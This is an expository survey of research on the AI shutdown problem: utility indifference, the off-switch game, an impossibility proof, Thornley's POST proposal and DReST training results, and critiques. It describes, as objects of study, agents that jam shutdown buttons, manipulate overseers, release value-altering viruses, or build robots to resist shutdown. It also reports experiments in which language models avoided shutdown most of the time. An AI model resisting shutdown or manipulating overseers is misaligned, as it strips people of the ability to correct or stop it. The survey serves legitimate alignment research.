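Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, identified what else is needed for indifference to keep people in charge. They call an agent *obedient* if it shuts down whenever a person asks it to. The person is *vigilant* if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would be better off stopping the agent than letting it continue. The agent is *cautious* if shutting it down would never leave the person worse off, on average, than some neutral level. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

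An agent that is obedient and cautious and ensures that people are vigilant benefits them on average, as Carey and Everitt proved. A compensated agent will behave well in this sense if:

- every first action that maximises normal utility given no request leaves the person vigilant;
- after every such action, the agent is still able to shut down;
- a request and the absence of one both have a positive probability, whatever the agent does;
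- shutting down is never harmful on average.

The shutdown utility must also penalise disobedience heavily enough. Even then, the result guarantees obedience only to requests that might actually occur.

The second condition rules out the factory agent that writes software to ignore the button. Taylor's intervention method, which Carey and Everitt call *causal indifference*, replaces this condition with a much weaker one, that some obedient policy exists. This is enough because the agent has a reason to choose its first action with a request in mind. The method also needs no assumption about the probability of a request, since the agent considers both cases.

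Neither method ensures vigilance by itself. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a person is equally likely to want the agent to stop or to continue. The person asks for what they want unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to request a shutdown they need. When manipulation brings the agent even a small reward of its own, both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person, whose expected utility is then −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had been shut down. As with the factory agent that takes copper from the button's wiring, preventing shutdown is a side effect of what the agent does and not its aim.

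Carey and Everitt also propose imposing vigilance, obedience and caution as constraints on whatever the agent maximises. This works by definition, but they admit that vigilance and caution depend on what the person really values. A designer who could specify those values exactly would have much less need for a shutdown button.

### A press as evidence

All these designs try to neutralise the effect of a press on the agent's utility. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats a press as information. In its model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

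Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, who knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −8 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The robot lets the person decide, because they will stop it exactly when stopping is better. It would give up as much as 4 to keep its off switch working, whereas a compensated agent would give up nothing. Its utility function also doesn't need to change when someone presses the switch, because the press changes only its beliefs about the action.

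Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for a robot, deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The result relies on the person's choice depending on the action's value. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the robot off, and the action had an expected value of 1, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot would rather act immediately.

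Deference also fails when people make enough mistakes. If the person in the example chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.5 × e × (−8) = 5 − 9e,

which is more than 1 as long as e is below 4/9. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it thinks there is a 95% chance that the action is worth +10, acting immediately is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so it defers only if e is below about 4%. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, any chance of a mistaken press is a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and think it is sometimes right. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

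The danger is that the robot may be confident and wrong. Carey and Everitt describe a robot that expects its own manipulation to distort what a person asks for. It manipulates the person and then reinterprets the request to undo the distortion. If the person was immune to manipulation, the robot misreads an accurate request, and the person's expected utility is −2/3. It would have been 2/3 if the robot had left the person alone and done as they asked. An off switch is supposed to protect people against such errors in the agent's beliefs, but whether the robot leaves the switch alone depends on those same beliefs.

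### Northland and Southland

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which appeared online by June 2023, shows that some failures of the various kinds of indifference can't all be removed together, although each looks like a separate flaw that a better formula might remove. The paper considers two conditions on an agent's preferences. Let U be the utility function that we want the agent to pursue, and let Press be the event to which it should be indifferent.

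- *Weak indifference*: if act A has higher expected utility than act B given Press, and also given No Press, the agent prefers A.
- *Sane pure bets*: if A and B give Press the same probability, and A has higher expected utility than B overall, the agent prefers A.

An agent that violates weak indifference accepts a worse result, whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, to change the chance of a press, while one that violates sane pure bets gives up expected utility without changing that chance.

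The proof uses a story about a war between Northland and Southland, exactly one of which will win. The agent may bet on either country, but it should be indifferent to which one wins. It sends its bet by a courier, who can go to either country. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He is also a persuasive pacifist who will urge the king there to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 0.1 chance of winning. In each act's name, the first letter stands for the courier's destination and the second for the country the agent bets on.

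| Act | Probability that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The last column is correct. For NN, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and for NS, 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.8. The other two acts are mirror images of these.

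The two conditions now require four preferences:

- NS over NN, by sane pure bets. The courier goes to Northland either way, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
- SS over NS, by weak indifference. SS is better by 0.1 whoever wins.
- SN over SS, by sane pure bets. The courier goes to Southland either way, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
- NN over SN, by weak indifference. NN is better by 0.1 whoever wins.

The agent must therefore prefer NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN, which is a cycle. No agent without cyclic preferences can satisfy both conditions in every decision.

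If the visited country wins with probability p and the fee is k, the same circle appears whenever k is positive and less than 1 − 2p. For example, when p is 0.1, any positive fee below 0.8 produces the circle. The author also argues that one can construct a similar problem for every utility function that gives different utilities to at least two outcomes.

A commenter translated the story into a shutdown problem, where a Northland victory stands for No Press and a Southland victory for Press. Sending the courier to Northland stands for behaving in a way that looks dangerous, so that the evaluators will probably shut the agent down, and sending him to Southland stands for behaving in a way that looks safe. Betting on Northland stands for building factories that are useful only if the agent keeps running, and betting on Southland stands for doing cautious work that anyone can interrupt without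 loss.

Weakening the first condition so that it covers only ties does not avoid the result. Under this more natural definition of indifference, the agent is indifferent between A and B if they have the same expected utility given Press, and also given No Press. Together with sane pure bets, this implies weak indifference. Suppose A is better than B in both cases, and let C be an act that gives Press the same probability as B does but has A's expected utility in each case. The agent prefers C to B by sane pure bets and is indifferent between A and C by the rule for ties, so it prefers A to B.

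### Reasoning by cases

The businessman reasoned by cases when he bought the property because he would have bought it under either president. Weak indifference requires the same reasoning about the button. This reasoning is sound if A and B give Press the same probability, because both acts' expected utilities then average over the two cases with the same weights. An act that is better in both cases is therefore better overall. For such choices, weak indifference adds nothing to sane pure bets.

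When an act affects the states, the weights differ from act to act and the argument fails. SS is better than NS by 0.1 whoever wins. But choosing SS instead of NS lowers the probability of a Southland victory by 0.8 and raises that of a Northland victory by the same amount. SS yields 1 if Southland wins and 0 if Northland wins, so the overall change is 0.1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.7.

Savage's sure-thing principle doesn't require an agent to prefer SS, because "Northland wins" isn't a state in his sense. He advises describing the states more carefully, so suppose that the courier would persuade either king or neither, and that a country whose king he fails to persuade wins the war.

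| Act | He would persuade a king (0.9) | He would not (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The agent can't influence these states, and the expected utilities are the same as before. But no act is now better than another in both columns, so the circle disappears. The proof therefore shows what happens when a designer requires the agent to reason by cases about an event it can influence, as utility indifference deliberately does. It doesn't expose a contradiction in expected utility theory.

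Each design has to give up at least one of the four preferences. The next table shows how several designs score the acts. Northland's victory replaces No Press, and the same utility function applies whoever wins.

| Design | NN | NS | SS | SN | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | NS or SN |
| Compensated agent | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | NN |
| Fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.65 | NN |
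| Fixed weights of 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | NN or SS |

The ordinary expected-utility maximiser violates weak indifference. It pays the courier's fee so that the country it bets on will probably win, just as the factory agent pays to jam its button. The off-switch robot is also an ordinary maximiser, and it violates weak indifference because it will pay to keep its switch working.

The compensated agent looks only at the Northland column. It satisfies weak indifference but prefers NN to NS, although both acts send the courier to the same place and NS is worth eight times as much. It makes the same mistake when it accepts the side bet against a press. In the proof's version of that bet, the wager stays in a sealed container until long after anyone could press the button, so it can't influence the press. The agent still accepts terrible odds.

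Fixed weights avoid the worst bets, but the theorem still applies. An act that is better in both cases always gets a higher score, so weak indifference holds and sane pure bets must fail somewhere. Olah and Taylor's rule, which requires weights that match the truth, can fail to give a stable answer. If the agent sends the courier to Northland, Southland's chance of winning is 0.9. With that probability held fixed, the best act is SS, which sends him to Southland and reduces its chance to 0.1. With 0.1 held fixed, the best act is NN, which raises it to 0.9 again. Intervening on the winner instead of conditioning doesn't help, since each payoff depends only on the act and on who wins. A stable answer exists if the agent may toss a coin between NN and SS, but each is really worth 0.1.

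Sane pure bets is the condition that lets an observer who knows U learn an agent's stored probability of a press from its bets. The theorem implies that an agent without circular preferences must sometimes bet against its own probabilities or sometimes give up utility to change the chance of a press. A designer who wants to avoid both has to restrict the choices the agent will face, or accept an agent that has no preference at all between some acts, as some later proposals do.

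The author leaves open whether the shutdown problem can be solved. An agent might violate one condition only in limited and harmless ways, and the author suggests deliberately looking for such agents.

### Whether the conditions are worth having

Some readers questioned weak indifference. One argued that a corrigible agent should want to be shut down if its users want that, rather than be indifferent to it. Another replied that if such an agent also prefers to keep running, it has an interest in its users not wanting to shut it down. It can serve that interest by being helpful, but also by letting them wrongly believe that it is helpful. The off-switch robot has the same problem if it can influence the person's decision.

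The commenter who translated the story attacked sane pure bets instead. In the commenter's example, an AI has the task of raising human intelligence with nanomedicine, and its normal utility is higher the sooner people benefit. It could run careful studies in cooperation with people, or it could release a virus that raises everyone's intelligence but also rewrites their values so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a press is almost zero either way, and the virus works sooner. If the two chances are exactly equal, sane pure bets requires the AI to prefer the virus.

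The example shows that the condition is too broad as a description of good behaviour, because it compares only the total probability of a press, not how each act produces it. Releasing the virus isn't a pure bet in any ordinary sense, because it removes people's ability to decide. A designer could reasonably limit the condition to acts that affect the button in the same way and differ only in what the agent stands to gain.

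Indifference still fails under this narrower condition. NN and NS send the same courier to the same king and differ only in the bet he carries, and the same is true of SS and SN. The limited condition therefore still applies to both pairs, so the circle remains.

The commenter proposed a rule that combines fixed weights with interventions on the button. They admitted that no utility function seemed to represent it and that the agent must therefore be irrational in some way, but thought this might be what we want. The rule may not make the AI reject the virus. If something outside the AI's control keeps the button unpressed, the virus still helps people sooner than the studies do, so the AI rejects it only if the shutdown utility counts heavily enough against it. In the war between Northland and Southland, an agent following the rule with equal weights chooses NN or SS, either of which is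 worth 0.1, when it could have had 0.8.

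## 2024 to 2026: agents without complete preferences about shutdown

Savage required an agent to rank any two acts, either by preferring one or being indifferent between them. The compensated agent, the agent with fixed weights and the off-switch robot all meet this requirement. In 2024 Thornley proved three theorems about shutdown to find out which requirements a designer might drop, and has since developed a proposal that drops this one.

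### Three theorems

In Thornley's model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The First Theorem covers the case where this choice changes only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it reliably tries to prevent a press. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably tries to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

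- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts what it will choose at the next step and judges its present actions accordingly.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
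- Transitivity: the agent's rankings carry over from one pair to the next, as in Savage's P1.
- Better chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. The Second Theorem shows that an agent can rarely lack such a preference if its preferences are *complete*, meaning that it can rank any two lotteries. Suppose its preferences also satisfy transitivity and option set independence, and it has no preference between X and Y. Then any lottery it ranks above X also ranks above Y, and any lottery it ranks below X also ranks below Y. The same holds with X and Y exchanged.

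The proof starts from completeness, which implies that the agent is indifferent between X and Y. Let X+ be something it prefers to X. It ranks X+ at least as high as X, and X at least as high as Y, so it ranks X+ at least as high as Y. If it also ranked Y at least as high as X+, it would have to rank X at least as high as X+, which contradicts its preference for X+. It therefore prefers X+ to Y. The other cases work the same way.

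Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of conditions and actions up to shutdown. The agent may discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down.

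The Third Theorem concerns agents that must give up utility to influence the button. It keeps option set independence, transitivity and completeness, and assumes that the agent cares only about its utility at each step and about when the button is pressed. It also assumes a little patience: in at least one case, the agent would give up some utility now for more later, and would refuse some extra utility now if that lost it enough later. Suppose such an agent prefers carrying on to shutting down. It also prefers carrying on with a small sacrifice now and a larger gain later to carrying on with neither. By transitivity, it prefers making the sacrifice and carrying on to making no sacrifice and shutting down. An agent that prefers shutting down will likewise make a sacrifice to bring shutdown about. More patient agents will give up more utility.

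Thornley looked through the conditions for one that a useful agent could violate. An agent without backward induction couldn't think even one step ahead. Armstrong's compensated agents violate option set independence, but they have the faults that Soares and colleagues found. Completeness remained a candidate.

### A gap that an improvement doesn't close

Savage's test for indifference was to add a tiny bonus to one of two options and see whether the agent then chose it. Some people fail this test without seeming confused. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips makes the mint better, but the person still has no preference between it and the pistachio. Someone who was indifferent would now prefer the mint, so this person's lack of preference is a *preferential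 gap* instead.

No single utility function can represent this, since pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint. But a gap has an advantage over indifference for a designer, because if the factory gets a better order, an indifferent agent will want to avoid shutdown, while an agent with a wide enough gap will still have no preference.

A large enough change to one option usually closes a person's gap. If the ice cream seller put raisins in the mint, Thornley would take the pistachio. The 2025 proposal requires a gap that no improvement, however large, can close.

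### From equal lengths to neutrality

Thornley proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). Such an agent has many preferences between trajectories that end in shutdown at the same time, and none between trajectories that end at different times. In the factory, it would prefer making 10 units to making 6 if both trajectories ended at noon, or if both ended in the evening. It would have no preference between making 6 units by a noon shutdown and making 10 by an evening shutdown, even if the 10 were increased to 10 million.

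Here "prefers" describes only behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Thornley argues that this need not lead the agent to choose at random whether to jam its button. He says that real choices are between *lotteries*, in which several lengths are possible, and that a competent agent gives every length some probability whatever it does. An agent that gave a length zero probability could never revise it by the usual rule for updating on evidence, and might bet everything against that length for no gain. Jamming the button should therefore change how likely each length is without making any length impossible. Thornley calls lotteries with the same set of possible lengths *same-length lotteries*, even when the probabilities differ.

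The argument then has two steps. In the first, POST leads to a rule about lotteries: the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. This requires three further conditions:

- Negative dominance: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.
- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never form a circle.
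- Non-arbitrariness: if the agent has any preference between lotteries whose possible lengths only partly overlap, it has one in the clearest cases, where one option is better in nearly every state and worse in none.

Negative dominance rules out preferences between lotteries with no lengths in common. For lotteries that share some but not all lengths, Thornley constructs six options. Each is better than the next in two of three equally likely states and not worse in the third, and the last is better than the first in the same way. Non-arbitrariness would then give the agent a cycle of preferences, which acyclicity forbids.

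The second step uses a condition that Thornley calls *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*. If a shop spins a wheel to pick your free ice cream, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you would not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. An agent that satisfies the condition would not pay either. Thornley expects ordinary training to produce this behaviour, because an agent sent to buy coffee would waste its owner's money by bribing the barista to hand it one of two identical cups.

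Since the agent has no preference between different lengths, it won't give anything up to shift probability between them. This is *Neutrality*: the agent chooses an act if it is better for the agent given some possible length and at least as good given every other. Jamming the button would leave the factory agent with one unit fewer whether it shuts down at noon or in the evening, so it leaves the button alone.

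For choices among more than two options, Thornley adds the condition that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one. The agent then never resists shutdown when it prefers another available option to resisting. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since time and energy spent on resistance can't go towards the agent's goals. An agent might still block shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient place. Thornley proposes having several shutdown mechanisms, so that an agent is unlikely to block them all this way.

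### The rule and the factory

Neutrality doesn't settle the choice between acts A and B, because A is better if the agent runs until evening and B is better if it shuts down at noon. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*. For each length l, the agent must satisfy the usual expected-utility axioms among lotteries of that length alone, which gives it a utility function u_l. Given two same-length lotteries X and Y, it chooses X if

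Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where X_l is what X yields given length l, and the sum runs over all the possible lengths. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the act. Here those probabilities don't appear.

The sum makes sense only if the utilities for different lengths share a scale. Thornley fixes the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between certain lotteries, a method adapted from Ramsey. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of shutting down at noon with 4 units or in the evening with none, and another gives an even chance of shutting down at noon with none or in the evening with 1. If the agent is indifferent between them, 4 units with a noon shutdown count as much as 1 unit with an evening shutdown.

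| | Evening (No Press) | Noon (Press), at a quarter per unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Act B | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Act A with the side bet | 11 | −250 | −239 |

The compensated agent accepted the side bet against a press, but this agent refuses it and chooses act A. If the designer had given units the same weight at both lengths, act B would have scored 12 and the agent would have chosen it.

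The same numbers illustrate the proof of the rule. Act A yields 10 in the evening and 0 at noon. By Neutrality, the agent prefers A to a slightly worse act that yields 9 and 0. Moving 2 of the 9 to noon gives an act that yields 7 and 2. Given a weak independence condition, the common scale makes the agent indifferent to this change. Act B yields 6 and 1.5, which is less at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers the act that yields 7 and 2 to B. By transitivity, the agent prefers A to B.

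### What its bets reveal

Thornley describes such agents as behaving like expected-utility maximisers that are certain they can't affect when they shut down. But Thornley stresses that they can have accurate beliefs about their influence and that POST only makes them not care about it. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on giving the agent a false belief, which it might later correct or which might damage its other beliefs.

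Thornley also notes that the scales can make the agent behave as if it had any probability distribution over lengths. This is the rescaling result again, with each length as a state. The factory agent gives a unit in No Press four times the weight of a unit in Press. An observer who assumes that units are worth the same in both states will therefore infer a probability of 0.2 for Press, but that figure comes from the scale the designer chose. The agent would bet the same way on its units if its stored probability for a press were 0.9.

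Thornley doesn't work out what this rule means for methods of measuring belief, but it would make Karni and Schmeidler's method fail. Their method compares bets with lotteries that stipulate the chance of a press. This agent trades units at four to one in both, whatever the stipulated chance, so the method would only return that chance. An observer could detect the fault by changing the stipulated chance from 0.5 to 0.1, because the inferred probability would change with it.

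Tsakas's proxy method needs bets that the agent still values after a press. It should therefore work for this agent, although it fails for a compensated one. In the example with the usual manager and the stricter one, the owners could still use bets that pay only after a noon shutdown and bets that pay only without a press to get the two figures they need to calculate the agent's stored probability for a press. The agent's choices can therefore reveal a belief about shutdown that it doesn't use when it weighs one length against another, provided the method's other assumptions hold.

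Whether the agent bets as badly as a compensated agent depends on the probability of a press that the designer sets. At 0.2, the agent would refuse a bet that gained 1 unit without a press and lost 1,000 after one. At one in 10,000, it would accept. If a press became 90% likely, an agent set at 0.2 would still accept a bet that gained 1 unit without a press and lost 2 after one. It would value the bet at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, but under its own stored beliefs the bet is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.7.

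This weakens one advantage that Thornley claims over Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly shut down before the investments pay off. Thornley wants agents to give early shutdown a small weight so that they will make long-term investments. But an agent with that weight, like Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, ignores the real probability of shutdown, so it would make these investments even when early shutdown was almost certain.

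With two lengths, the rule gives the same choices as the fixed weights that Arbital's article described, set to 0.8 and 0.2, so the 2023 impossibility proof applies to it. The agent satisfies weak indifference and must sometimes bet against its own probabilities.

### Recklessness and managing the news

Ignoring the chance of shutdown can make an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and 1% if it steals. Working therefore earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3. But the agent ignores those chances, and stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down, so it steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to count theft as a loss.

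The agent can also manage the news by making its own survival better evidence of good luck. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets a chance to earn $3 later, and if it gets the chance, it will probably shut down before it can collect. The agent can build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown in that case. Given that the agent lasts until the final step, it expects $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it, because lasting that long is now better evidence that the toss gave it the chance. Given an earlier shutdown, it expects $2 either way. It therefore builds the robot if doing so is free.

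Thornley expects this to matter little in practice. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it. Once the coin has landed, the agent won't spend resources to resist shutdown, so it can manage the news only by binding itself in advance. It would also bind itself in whatever way uses the fewest resources. That way is unlikely to be hidden, since the agent won't spend resources to avoid the shutdown that might follow discovery. These replies don't remove the incentive, and they depend on how many resources such commitments require. A capable agent might find some that require few.

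### Money pumps and later completion

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it worse off than when it started. Suppose an agent with POST can run until evening and make 10 units. It has no preference between this and shutting down at noon with 6 units, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the noon shutdown and running until evening with 9 units, so it may swap again and end up one unit worse off than if it had not traded.

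Critics of incomplete preferences worry that a capable agent would notice this danger and complete its preferences to protect itself. It would then have preferences about when it shuts down, and the Second Theorem would apply. Thornley replies that the agent can use *resolute choice*, making a plan and sticking to it. An agent that gave up 10 units in the evening can then refuse to accept 9. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets past events affect what the agent prefers now. Thornley answers that an agent can behave this way, which is all a designer needs to know.

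Thornley's own theory contains a further reply. Under Neutrality+, the agent has complete preferences among same-length lotteries, and Thornley expects it to face only such lotteries once deployed. The gaps in its preferences matter in training, where it learns to choose at random between different lengths. The series of trades above requires options with definite and different lengths, so it shouldn't arise after deployment.

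A different money pump might. Agents that follow Neutrality also violate the independence axiom, as Thornley shows with three lotteries:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| X | Utility 1 (probability 0.8) | Utility 6 (probability 0.2) |
| Y | Utility 1 (probability 0.2) | Utility 5 (probability 0.8) |
| Z | None | Utility 1 (certain) |

The agent prefers X to Y, because X is better given two steps and equal given one. If each is mixed half and half with Z, then given two steps the mixture with X is worth (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6, or about 1.8, and the mixture with Y is worth (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9, or about 2.8. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Y, although independence requires it to prefer the mixture with X.

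There are also money pumps for violations of independence, so Thornley accepts that an agent might change its preferences to escape them and then resist shutdown. He replies, as he does about managing the news, that such changes are likely to be difficult and use a lot of resources, and that the agent will make them in the way that uses the fewest, which people can probably see. This defence is weaker than the one for incompleteness because it relies on people noticing in time.

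### Training agents to choose at random

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding what they do, usually produces agents that settle on one best action in each situation. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) instead trained agents to choose randomly between trajectory lengths, using a reward called DReST ("Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories"). The agent goes through a task many times and gets less reward for choosing a length it has chosen before. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

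They tested the reward on simple agents in *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time, and found that the agents learned both parts of this policy. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) studied deep reinforcement learning agents and language models. In their gridworlds, an agent collects coins and can delay its shutdown by stepping on a button.

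They scored each policy on two measures. *Neutrality*, in this experimental sense, is

−Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l),

which is highest when the agent chooses every length equally often. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a split of 90 to 10 scores about 0.47. *Usefulness* is the number of coins collected as a fraction of the most that any policy could expect to collect in the same number of steps, averaged over the lengths that the agent chooses.

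On boards kept for testing, agents trained with DReST scored 11% higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward when the training algorithm was PPO, and 18% higher when it was A2C. The language models scored near the maximum on both measures.

High scores on these measures don't show that an agent will refuse to sacrifice anything to influence its shutdown. Cullen and colleagues therefore gave the language models a different kind of problem, in which they could give something up to change when shutdown occurred. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small by current standards.

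| | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 0.59, 0.01 | 0.53, 0.00 |

The two rows give different impressions of the same models. If the models always gave their most likely answer, they would now almost never pay to influence shutdown. If Qwen instead picked answers at random according to their probabilities, as language models often do, it would still pay about 30% of the time, whereas a fully neutral agent would never pay.

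A version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* posted on the forum LessWrong covers four language models. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower for models fine-tuned with DReST than for models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. On a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. A neutral agent would ignore the size of that gain, but these reductions alone don't show that the trained models ignore it.

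### Utilities with strict priority

A designer can also keep complete preferences and put safety ahead of everything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, published February 2026) does this in a version of the off-switch game where neither the person nor the agent sees everything. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. The agent has five separate utilities, which reward it, in order of priority, for waiting, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

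Nayebi multiplies each of the five utilities by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 100, 50, 40, 30 and 1. Acting without waiting changes the first utility from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 200. The most the agent could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task together is 80 + 30 + 20 = 130, so it waits, whatever the task offers. Nayebi proves that with large enough gaps between the weights, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and causes as little irreversible change as possible, and pursues the task only within those limits. Another theorem gives an upper bound on the chance of failure if the agent has learned its utilities slightly wrong.

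Strict priority for waiting would violate the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers waiting and making 10 units to waiting and making 6, and prefers either to acting without permission. Continuity requires the agent to accept a small enough risk of acting without permission in exchange for the extra 4 units. An agent that puts waiting strictly first would refuse any such risk.

Nayebi calls the combined utility lexicographic, which usually means strict priority, but a weighted sum with finite weights satisfies continuity. With the weights above and the other utilities equal, waiting and making 10 units scores 110, waiting and making 6 scores 106, and acting without permission and making nothing scores −100. The agent would accept up to about a 1.9% risk of acting without permission to make the extra 4 units. The proof for a single decision still holds because the agent in that case controls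 with certainty whether it waits.

This agent leaves its switch alone whether it thinks the probability of a press is 0.01 or 0.99, so an observer cannot infer its beliefs from that choice. But when it chooses among equally safe plans, it compares tasks in the usual way, using its stored probabilities. An observer could learn as much from its bets as from an ordinary agent's, but would face the same difficulty with state-dependent utility. The design depends on correct definitions of a working switch and an irreversible effect, and Soares and colleagues had warned that agents will look for loopholes in such definitions.

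### Whether shutdown is the right problem

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that these results show what many people think they do. Researchers often cite the shutdown problem in reply to the suggestion that people could simply turn off a dangerous AI. Thorstad argues that the relevant task is then the narrower one of building competent agents that shut down on request when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, and that don't try to prevent such requests. An agent that resists shutdown during a harmless task may not be evidence that this narrower task is difficult. Thorstad also drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, since it may be good for an agent to encourage people to stop it before a disaster.

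Thorstad's main objection to the First Theorem is that an agent may prefer to keep running and yet prefer to shut down once someone has asked it to. Thorstad's dog, similarly, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it manipulates the button after a request, and so violates Thornley's condition of indifference to attempted manipulation. Thornley had argued that it would be hard to train a strong and general aversion to manipulation. Thorstad replies that an agent could heed an urgent warning of catastrophe even if it fell well short of always doing what people want.

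This addresses disobedience better than it addresses interference with shutdown requests. An agent that obeys every request may still have a reason to stop people from making one. The agents with a fixed shutdown reward that Soares and colleagues studied had this fault. An agent that treats a request as evidence has the same weakness as the off-switch robot, which stops deferring when it is confident enough that the person is mistaken.

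The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thorstad examines a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling the models that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three models when the instructions also explained how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour, and points out that none of the tasks involved serious harm.

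Thorstad objects that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. In one gridworld, an agent can collect more coins by stepping on a button that extends its run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent steps on the button, but one trained with DReST does so only about half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad compares the DReST agent to someone who doesn't pay tax because they would be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

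Thornley had considered a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Whether you later find the windscreen intact or smashed, you would rather not have paid, but paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley answers that you prefer an intact windscreen to a smashed one, whereas an agent with POST has no preference between a long run and a short one, so the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

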